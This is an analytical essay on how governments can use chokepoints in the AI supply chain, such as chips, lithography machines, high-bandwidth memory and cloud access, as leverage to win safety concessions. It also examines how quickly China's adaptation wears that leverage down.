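# When to use coercive leverage over AI development and when to hold it in reserve

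## What coercive leverage over AI is and who holds it

A government can put pressure on an AI developer, or on a rival state, by cutting off something the target needs, such as chips, the machines that make chips, access to other companies' models, or customers. But a target that loses a supply starts to stockpile, smuggle, redesign its products or find another supplier, so the next cut-off hurts less. A government that wants a safety commitment therefore has to decide whether to use such a measure now or keep it in reserve.

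Coercive leverage is the ability to penalize an actor, or to withhold a benefit from it, in order to change what it does. Adaptation is whatever the target does to need the withheld thing less. China's supply of AI chips illustrates both. After the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, official Nvidia exports to China paused. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that by April 2026 the Chinese company Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on rated specifications. But the adaptation was far from complete. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and their share had been shrinking. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, but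 Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

One government can coerce another country's companies because so much trade runs through so few places. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this practice "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. They argue that global networks, such as those in banking and communications, tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect") or monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). For AI, monitoring may prove as useful as exclusion, since a government that extracts a promise from a developer needs a way to check whether the developer keeps it.

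### The supply chain and its chokepoints

A chokepoint is a good or service that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot soon replace. In Folkman's January 2026 interview, *Edward Fishman on the evolution of economic statecraft*, Fishman, a former US State Department official, ranks the dollar first among American chokepoints, then names AI chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that chips from Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of advanced AI chips at "something like 80%." The difference matters little to a foreign buyer, because all three companies are American and fall under the same export rules.

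These companies design chips but rely on foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to fabricate them. The main foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, which held 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those shares are only a rough guide to AI chips because they cover all foundry work, including phone processors and power controllers. TSMC has challengers at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both reached the market with chips of the newest, 2-nanometre generation before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But these challengers are little help to a Chinese developer, since Intel is American and Samsung is South Korean.

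Foundries print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, as Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) notes. ASML's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in dismissing competitors, says in Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) that he sees no competitive threat from Chinese lithography makers. He calls their progress insignificant and their drive insufficient.

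ASML can also afford to lose Chinese customers more easily than it once could, because they account for less of its revenue and it can sell the machines to other buyers. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reports that the company expected China's share of its revenue to fall from 33% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026, and that its planned output will not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028.

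AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supplied 50% and 33% of it in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron supplied 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). No Chinese company has a visible share, although the Chinese memory maker CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the wider market for working memory in a year.

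Most finished AI chips end up in the data centres of a few American companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta rent out part of what they own. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, so a government can put pressure on either developer through its suppliers. Among cloud services of every kind, Amazon had 28% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. A single cloud company's refusal would probably not stop a developer for long, because the developer could rent elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the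 leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power. A government order that bound every provider at once would be harder to avoid.

The last point of leverage is access to the finished model. Most leading developers keep their models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can cut off a customer, or a government can tell it to. This works only while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, stay private. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and nobody can withdraw it.

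Companies own these chokepoints, so a government has leverage only as far as its law reaches. The United States does not build EUV machines and fabricates few of the leading AI chips. It reaches foreign factories partly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The rule has force because those factories rely on tools from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. American controls still work better when the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments cooperate, partly because of the economics of market shares.

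*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that controlling 95% of an input gives a supplier far more power than controlling 85%. At 95%, other suppliers can cover 5% of the market. At 85%, they can cover 15%, which gives buyers three times as much to fall back on. By comparison, a fall from 45% to 35% would increase the outside supply by less than a fifth. When control is nearly complete, one allied government that breaks ranks or one small new competitor can therefore weaken it out of proportion to its size. CXMT, for example, would not need to match SK Hynix to weaken a memory embargo. A tenth of the market for high-bandwidth memory might be enough, if its chips were good enough to use.

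### The levers

Some levers come from the supply chain, and others from a government's position as a regulator, customer or source of raw materials. The speeds below are rough estimates based on how each measure works.

| Lever | Main holders | Typical target | How quickly it bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | United States, with Taiwan and South Korea | Chinese developers and cloud companies | Deliveries stop at once; the shortage builds over months, because installed chips keep running |
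| Chipmaking equipment controls | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Chinese foundries and memory makers | Years for new machines; sooner for spare parts and servicing |
| Denial of model access | Developers and their home governments, chiefly the United States | Foreign companies and users | Hours or days, but weakly where a similar model is free to download |
| Market access | European Union, United States, China | Developers that sell there | Usually months, since legal proceedings come first |
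| Procurement | Any government that buys AI | Developers and contractors that sell to it | Days to months, as contracts end |
| Critical minerals | China | Makers of chips, chip machines and other hardware | Weeks to months, as stocks run down |

Chip controls act slowly but can still have a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a country that kept all its chips but added none would lose about 70% of its share of world capacity in a year. Chinese developers have not been cut off this completely, because they can buy chips from Huawei, rent computing capacity abroad and smuggle chips in. Chip controls limit a developer's future growth much more than what it can do this week, so they suit a long negotiation better than an emergency.

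China holds the leverage over minerals, and it works quickly. Fishman told Folkman that Chinese export controls on rare earths, which followed the American tariffs of April 2025, shut down some factories in the United States and alarmed the Trump administration. This leverage extends to lithography, because ASML relies on Chinese rare earths for critical components, as TrendForce reported in 2025. Although the Netherlands can withhold lithography machines that China cannot build, making them requires materials that China can withhold, so a government that counts only its own chokepoints will overestimate its leverage.

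Market access and procurement put pressure on a company through its revenue. The pressure is stronger when the company earns more from the market or agency in question, and a developer with plenty of other customers can leave. A government can use both levers on its own companies as well as foreign ones. Governments can also put pressure on domestic developers over their models, as the US government did in June 2026 when it issued an order to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

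### Threats, measures and relief

With any of these levers, a government can threaten to impose a measure unless the target meets some condition, or it can impose the measure. It can also grant relief, which means lifting or easing the measure, usually in exchange for something. Fishman compares the traditional use of sanctions to a penalty box, where the target sits out until it changes its behaviour and then rejoins the normal economy. Holding a measure means keeping it available without imposing it, with or without an open threat.

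Threats serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. Deterrence aims to prevent an act. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in the 1960s, aims to make someone act or stop something they have already begun. The United States would be deterring a rival if it threatened to end chip sales should the rival steal an American model's weights, and compelling it if it withheld chips until the rival admitted inspectors to its data centres. A government trying to deter can wait, and it succeeds if the target never commits the act. A government trying to compel has to say what it wants and by when, and the target has to give in publicly.

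Deterrence is already part of AI strategy, though the threatened penalty is sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a balance called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls the stability of such an arrangement ambiguous and rates its risk of war as high. It argues that the arrangement holds only while states can see into one another's projects and interfere with them. Trade measures carry less danger of escalation, but they need some of the same visibility, because a government cannot punish a training run that it does not know about.

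A government's leverage runs out with use, and this can happen in two ways. One is that the target adapts to a measure the government has imposed. Clayton and colleagues used language models to look for such reactions in company documents, including analyst reports and earnings calls. They found that Chinese firms responded to US semiconductor controls by increasing their own research and development. Company statements cannot show whether the extra research produced usable chips, and how quickly chip controls lose their effect is a separate question.

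The other way is to trade the leverage away. The United States might promise not to restrict a certain class of chip in return for inspections. The target keeps its supplier and has less reason to build a substitute, but the United States cannot use that threat while the promise lasts. A trade at least gets something definite in return, while an imposed measure may hurt the target badly and still produce no concession.

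Leverage held in reserve can also weaken, because targets prepare for measures they expect. After 2014, Russia built domestic payment systems and connected itself to Chinese ones, which Clayton and colleagues say helped blunt the sweeping sanctions of 2022. Bystanders also prepare. When a country leaves a payment network or technology platform for fear of coercion, the network becomes less useful to those who remain, which gives more of them reason to leave. The same economists conclude that a dominant power can gain by credibly limiting its own use of coercion. On that view, pressure on one AI developer reduces leverage by more than that developer's own adaptation does, because every other buyer of American chips is watching and may adapt too.

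### What the leverage could buy

A safety concession is a commitment by a state or a developer that lowers AI risk. It is worth bargaining for only if the government seeking it can tell whether the other side has kept it.

Testing before release is the most modest example. A developer agrees to give a government institute or an independent evaluator access to each new model before releasing it. The evaluators run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. If the company lets them access the servers that customers use, they can check that it has not swapped or altered the model since the tests, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights on those servers with one of the weights they tested. The commitment doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, because those are never released.

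A larger concession is to open data centres to inspection and account for the chips inside. Hendrycks and colleagues propose monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and adding geolocation features to chips, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states. Inspectors could use the same methods to check a great power's declaration, by comparing the chips manufacturers sold with the chips in its data centres. Smuggled chips would be harder to find because no official sales record would lead an inspector to them. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled to China in 2024 despite export controls.

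The most demanding concession is a limit on training itself. Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI work, and eventually to use it for an international halt on frontier development. An agreement between rivals to slow down together is a pacing deal. Monitors could check one today because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and clusters of that size are hard to hide. They would need to know where the clusters are, how large a training run each has carried out, and whether an operator has split one run across several sites. The search could start with the handful of companies that own most of the hardware for American developers, but it would also have to cover the data centres abroad where Chinese developers rent capacity. Barnett and Scher leave open exactly which computing power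 monitors would have to watch after a halt, and they warn that training may not always need so many chips.

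## Choosing the aim: slowing a rival, deterring an act or buying a concession

Whether a government should use its leverage or hold it depends on what it wants. To slow a rival, a strategy known as denial, it should impose the measure early and keep it in place whatever the rival offers in return, because every month of open supply gives the rival more chips that will keep running after a cut-off. To deter an act, it should hold the measure back, because a target that already suffers the penalty has less to lose by going ahead. To buy a safety concession, it can impose the measure or only threaten it, but it has to be willing to lift the measure or drop the threat, because that relief is the target's reward for complying.

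### Fishman's case for choosing first

Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sorts economic pressure by purpose. Some sanctions only stigmatize their target, such as a corrupt dictator whom nobody expects to reform. Others wear an adversary down by denying it technology, capital or markets, and Fishman puts American chip controls on China under both Biden and Trump in this group. The most ambitious measures are coercive. The Biden administration used warnings to try to deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, and the Trump administration used "maximum pressure" to try to compel Iran to change its behavior.

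Fishman uses Taiwan to show that these purposes can require opposite policies. To deter a Chinese invasion, he would have Washington make China more dependent on American technology and keep the cut-off in reserve, so that Xi Jinping would have a lot to lose when deciding whether to invade. To weaken China so that an invasion is less likely to succeed, he would have Washington cut off the technology now, because attrition achieves little once fighting has begun unless the war is long.

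AI policy has the same split, because a threat to end chip sales works only while the sales continue, but slowing Chinese training means stopping them. Fishman sees both policies in the Trump administration, where Secretary of State Marco Rubio's camp wanted tighter controls and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted China "addicted" to American chips. He thinks either policy could be right, depending on the objective, but objects to switching back and forth between them. Beijing has recently held back its own leverage. In November 2026 it extended a pause on mineral export curbs while keeping the option to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

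One weakness in the deterrence half of Fishman's argument is that the target has to stay dependent. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares two ways to control chips. Under "freeze-in-place", Washington bars chips above a fixed level of performance. Under a "sliding scale", it permits better American chips as Chinese ones improve, in the hope that Chinese developers will keep buying American. But the sliding scale also gives Beijing another reason to fund Huawei, since better Huawei chips push Washington to permit better American ones. Rhodium Group expects Chinese developers to favour Nvidia in the near term, because its software is easier to use, while helping to build an alternative. This kind of leverage probably suits a threat that has to work within a year or two better than one that has to last a decade.

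Fishman also advises against tightening in small steps, whatever the goal, because the target starts adapting after the first step. That advice fits denial better than bargaining, where a government may want to keep some leverage back for the next round.

### When one measure serves two aims

A government with several levers can use each for a different aim. The United States could press for tighter limits on lithography machines to slow China's foundries, and sell chips to keep Chinese developers dependent. The limits would support the sales, because American chips give Washington more bargaining power while China cannot make enough of its own. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, says that selling chips to take customers from Chinese chipmakers would work best alongside tougher equipment controls. He also says that the Dutch government may not want to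 further restrict ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, while Washington lets Nvidia sell chips to China.

It is harder to use one measure both to slow a rival and to buy a concession. Suppose that lifting a chip control would help China exactly as much as it would hurt the United States, as two governments in a race might assume, and that a verified limit on training would cost China 4 points and benefit the United States by 10. If the control is worth 3 points, China refuses to accept the limit in exchange for relief, because the relief is worth less than the limit costs. If the control is worth 6, both sides gain from the trade. If it is worth 12, the United States refuses, because it would lose more by lifting the control than it would gain from the limit. These numbers are invented, but they show how a control can slow a rival so effectively that its holder will never trade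 it.

One way round this is to trade relief for concessions in stages. Phillips-Robins explains that export licences allow this because the Commerce Department can set how many chips a licence covers, when it expires and what other conditions apply, and can revoke it. Officials could approve small lots and hold back each one until Beijing made progress on some American goal. He argues that the balance of computing power depends most on whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

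The administration had already rationed chips this way in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partnerships involving millions of advanced chips. The first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000, reportedly in part because Lutnick was pressing Emirati leaders to deliver the investment they had promised. The case shows that a government can ration relief to get something in return, but Lutnick wanted investment, which is easier to measure than safety.

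Even selling chips in small lots is only partly reversible, because the buyer keeps the chips already delivered. Each lot should therefore be small enough that the government could bear the loss if the target took the chips and broke its promise.

The target also has to know what concession would get the measure lifted. Rhodium Group notes that after Washington reversed its 2025 ban on the H20, Lutnick suggested that the reversal was a concession for rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such trade. If a target cannot tell whether a measure is negotiable, or what would be accepted in return, it has little reason to make an offer.

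### Control, diffusion and leverage

American policymakers face a similar choice over exports to friendlier countries. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, drew on dozens of interviews to describe three strategies, mainly for exports to emerging powers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He calls the groupings crude, and some people favour different strategies for different technologies.

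A strategy of control keeps advanced chips, large computing clusters and model weights within a small group of close allies. The best argument for it is that if AI will soon transform the balance of power, even a short lead may matter a great deal, and a less friendly state could seize a data centre on its soil or steal the models inside. Control also has a safety argument, since each new country at the frontier adds a competitor with a reason to cut corners on testing. The strategy appeals to national security officials and to people who expect rapid progress, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic makes a related case about China, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their lead in computing power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The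 strategy depends on American and allied dominance of the supply chain, which Winter-Levy doubts will last forever.

Supporters of diffusion want to export American AI quickly, before China can offer a good substitute. Customers who build on one country's chips and cloud services find it expensive to switch, so the first seller has an advantage. Chipmakers, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz tend to favor this approach, at least on the controls that affect them, as do analysts who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They warn that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow. ITIF, an American technology think tank, extends the argument to China in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It expects chip sales there to divert money from Chinese competitors and keep leading AI firms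 reliant on American technology. Few of them want to coerce anyone, but their policy would build the dependence that Fishman's form of deterrence needs.

A strategy of leverage grants access country by country in return for commitments. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI want the commitments to be about AI itself. A buyer might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, check who rents large amounts of computing power and register where its chips are. Others would ask for distance from Huawei, military access or support at the United Nations. The best argument for bargaining is that American leverage will shrink anyway as Chinese chip production grows, so Washington should get something for it first. But negotiators can misjudge what the chips are worth, and talks take time. Microsoft complained about waiting for licences for its partnership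 with the Emirati company G42 even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. Heim and O'Keefe's version is better for a government that cares mainly about safety, because every unrelated demand uses up some of what the buyer is willing to concede.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule set limits on chip exports to most countries. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes it as an attempt to balance control, promotion and leverage. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out whether one rule could achieve all three.

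Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations of how fast AI will advance. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* summarizes an argument by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is close. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development, as central to the debate over American controls. Expecting fast progress makes both each month of denial and a limit on training more valuable, so a government worried about safety would still have to judge which gains more before deciding whether to trade one for the other.

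### Whether export controls should be for sale

Some critics think governments should never bargain with export controls. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that historically the controls "were never treated as bargaining chips". Officials adjusted them when an adversary's behaviour changed, technology reduced a risk or a new threat appeared. CSIS argues that trading them for economic concessions makes allies doubt the security case for joining in.

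Trading away a restriction can also use up leverage for little in return. In 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction a few weeks later. Beijing had by then moved funding to Chinese software companies, and CSIS reports that its sense of urgency outlasted the ban. Bargaining also interferes with denial. After the trade truce of October 2025, by CSIS's account, Washington effectively paused all export control actions that could affect China. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its chip rules again in November 2026. This was days before a summit with Xi, and IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) reports that the two governments were also pursuing cooperation on AI risks at the time.

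The historical claim is too sweeping. In 2018 American export controls brought the Chinese telecoms company ZTE close to collapse, and Fishman recounts that it survived because Xi personally asked Trump for a reprieve. CSIS's own rule also allows for a safety bargain, since it lets officials ease a control when an adversary changes its behaviour. If the United States restricts chips because it fears dangerous Chinese AI, it can consistently ease the restriction in return for limits on training that inspectors can check, whereas easing it in return for rare earths would not reduce the danger.

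Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* proposes that Washington announce which controls are not negotiable. It separates foundational controls, which protect long-term security, from transactional ones, which are imposed in order to be traded away. Its clearest example of a transactional control is the 2025 restriction on ethane, a petrochemical ingredient that China could buy elsewhere. Such an announcement would reassure allies, but it would make limits on AI harder to negotiate. China is unlikely to accept a limit on training in return for ethane. It most wants the foundational controls lifted, so if Washington rules out ever trading them, it gives up its best means of winning a large concession. Washington would do better to say that it will trade those controls only for verified limits on AI.

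Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, objects mainly to deals that serve no strategy. She describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China for 15% of the revenue, then approved a more capable Nvidia chip for 25%. The payments raise money without requiring anything of China. She asks why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up Chinese sales to enforce a policy that Washington undermines. She also notes that commitments made through formal rules are hard to trade away. This helps denial, because companies and allies can rely on the rules when they plan, but it hampers bargaining.

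Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chip controls can be relied on so heavily, because smuggling gets round them and better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. These are good reasons not to base a permanent policy on chips, but weaker reasons not to bargain with them, since a fading advantage may be worth trading while it still has value.

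Some advocates of a pause in AI development want to keep the controls as leverage to negotiate one. They argue that a rival will agree to stop only if the alternative is a race it is losing, so Washington should give up its advantage only as part of a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one.

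Other supporters of a pause disagree. alesziegler, in a series of forum posts titled *alesziegler's quick takes*, also expects China to refuse second place but thinks that chip controls make an equal deal less likely, because they antagonize Chinese leaders and, if they work, enlarge the lead that Washington would have to give up. alesziegler wonders whether this is why the superpowers agreed to nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fits that theory poorly, because the American arsenal was still far larger, although the treaty limited tests rather than the number of weapons.

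The objection is strongest against controls already in force, which can widen the American lead month by month, while a threatened control does not widen it until Washington imposes it. For a pacing deal, that favours holding further restrictions in reserve and stating openly that they will follow if China refuses to negotiate, provided that China believes the threat.

### What to settle before imposing anything

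The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* asks what end state American controls are supposed to reach and how to measure success. A government seeking a safety concession needs a more detailed answer, starting with the act it wants, because a demand for "safer AI" gives the target nothing definite to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes capping the number of computing operations used in training and having monitors track chips and verify their use. The American chip controls of 2022 came with no comparable demand, so Beijing had no offer to accept. Fishman describes them as a way to contain China's capabilities rather than change its behaviour.

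The demand also has to go to someone who can meet it. A developer can agree to testing before release, but only a government can impose a national limit on training. Pressure on a chip supplier may hurt the developer without affecting the officials who would have to admit inspectors.

The choice of lever depends partly on the deadline. Chip controls, for example, act too slowly to stop a training run that will finish in three weeks. A deadline should also give the target enough time to comply, or it will look like a pretext for imposing the measure anyway.

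Inspectors need a way to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners record their chips and where they keep them. It also considers export controls shared by all the parties, and warns that such agreements seem hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them. Inspectors would therefore need to keep checking the target after it gets relief, for as long as the deal lasts.

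Last, officials have to decide whether they would lift the measure. If they value the slowdown more than anything the target could offer, their aim is denial, and they should impose the measure early rather than spend months on an offer they do not mean. If they would lift it, they should establish beforehand who has the power to do so, because a president's promise of relief is worth much less if Congress can keep the measure in force.

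## Measuring how fast the leverage wears out

A government that wants a safety concession also needs to know how long its leverage will last. It loses some leverage while it holds a measure in reserve (passive wear) and more once it imposes the measure and the target adapts (wear from use). Blaming its own controls for every Chinese advance will make it too reluctant to use them, while thinking every advance was inevitable will make it use them too freely.

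### Separating the two kinds of wear

A workable way to measure leverage over computing power is to take the capacity a target wants to add over the next year and estimate the share it cannot get without the holder's permission. If the target can get a fraction F of that capacity in other ways, the leverage is 1 − F. This is the share the target stands to lose if the holder cuts it off and, after a cut-off, the share it would gain from relief.

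The estimate takes four steps:

1. Work out F just before the measure takes effect, counting the target's stocks, domestic production, smuggled goods and rented capacity.
2. Project how F would have changed if the government had held the measure back, using the target's earlier progress and its progress on similar goods that nobody restricted.
3. Work out F today, with the measure in force.
4. Compare the three figures. The rise from the starting figure to the projection is passive wear, and the difference between the projection and today's figure is wear from use.

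Suppose a target could replace 10% of its supply when a cut-off began and can replace 45% three years later, and would have reached 20% without the cut-off. The leverage has fallen from 90% to 55%, with 10 points lost to passive wear and 25 to use. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut-off. If the target would have reached 35% anyway, passive wear accounts for 25 points and use for 10, so any estimate of the split has to be a range.

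Wear from use can also be negative, meaning that using leverage makes it last longer. If China had been free to buy EUV machines, which print the finest circuits, its foundries would probably make better chips today and its developers would need fewer foreign chips. The ban on those machines has therefore probably slowed the wear on the chip controls.

### How China has adapted since 2019

The controls on advanced chipmaking began with lithography. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China (Low, Turner and Dean, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, 2026). No EUV machine has entered the country since. In October 2022 Washington restricted advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It later extended the restrictions to redesigned chips, more kinds of equipment and high-bandwidth memory, but has also eased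 some of them through licences and truces.

Chinese companies bought equipment while they could. According to Low and colleagues, China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, between 2021 and 2024. The best of these, immersion machines, can make 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC first produced in 2018, by printing a pattern in several passes. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* that the EUV ban has held but that the older machines have brought Huawei close to making advanced AI chips by the millions.

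Huawei also relied on a stock of TSMC-made dies, the bare chips inside a processor. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the stock would run out within nine months. A stockpile of components hides a shortage until it is used up, so output in the first years of a control can make it look weaker than it is. A stock of machines is more useful, because a foundry can keep producing with them for years if it can get spare parts and servicing.

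Nvidia also adapted by designing slower chips that stayed within the American limits. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 790,000 chips of two such models, the A800 and H800, that China acquired before Washington banned them in 2023. Redesigned chips weaken a control, but the target still depends on the same supplier, and Washington still has better chips to offer as relief. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20 and contains a type of memory that the United States bans from export to China when sold separately. Selling China the H200 therefore eases its shortages of both processing power and memory.

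#### Domestic chips and memory

Huawei makes the main Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that even the best of these, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia has sold since 2022. It also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei can make millions of chips and still be this far behind because each one is much weaker. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, and that the company is developing its own memory and linking its chips into large clusters. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

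Fabrication may no longer be the tightest constraint. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's main foundry, would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies.

Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck. The news site Forkast reports that Huawei had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough in theory for at most 1.6 million Ascend dies. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow, but not by enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030. A tighter memory embargo would therefore probably hurt Huawei more than further limits on finished Nvidia chips, at least until its stocks run out and Chinese memory makers can replace them.

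#### Lithography

China has made less progress in replacing lithography machines. By July 2026 a Shanghai company, Aishengna, had delivered its first five immersion machines and begun testing in a chip factory for 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China makes five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and that a Chinese EUV prototype has not made any chips.

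In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, compared with hundreds of watts for commercial sources. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the system is three to five years from mass production. A complete machine could take longer because it also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving parts.

Low and colleagues use ASML's history to forecast Chinese progress. They suggest starting from the mid-2030s for large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion machines and the late 2030s for EUV, then adjusting for China's advantages, such as state support and the chance to learn from ASML's designs. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis sounds much more optimistic about China, predicting in March 2026 that it would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. The EUV forecasts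 may be closer than they sound, since Low and colleagues point out that the term "pre-commercial" would have fit ASML's own EUV machines from 2006 to 2019.

#### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling gives Chinese developers better chips than they can buy at home, but it does not free China from American suppliers. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The median estimate was about 140,000, or 6 to 10% of the country's AI computing capacity. That estimate is two years old, and Chatham House said in April 2026 that the trade appeared to be growing.

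Chinese companies could add more computing power by renting it abroad. Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025, and that customers can rent about 9 million of them. By that estimate, Chinese companies' 5% share of the world's AI computing power is roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. Renting a tenth of those 9 million would nearly double their total.

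How much they actually rent is harder to establish. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a know-your-customer scheme, which would make cloud companies check who their customers are. Rented chips still give the United States leverage that works quickly, because a cloud company can close an account in a day.

#### The remaining gap

Counting chips understates the gap in computing power between the United States and China. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a threefold difference. Epoch AI, which measures computing power instead, says that Chinese companies together owned less of it than any one of the top American cloud companies.

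CSIS itself warns against relying on national totals. It argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the American leaders, and that China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips. But Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in November 2026. To match American clusters as they grow, China would have to do more than gather the chips it already has.

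These figures allow a rough estimate of the remaining leverage over finished chips. Suppose that, with open supply, Chinese companies would buy the equivalent of 20% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's production would cover less than a fifth of that demand, leaving leverage of over 80%. If other Chinese chipmakers, smugglers and foreign cloud companies covered another 30 percentage points of that demand, the leverage would be about 50%. The 20% and the 30 points are guesses, but the estimate shows why Huawei can dominate sales in China while Chinese developers still have a lot to gain from relief.

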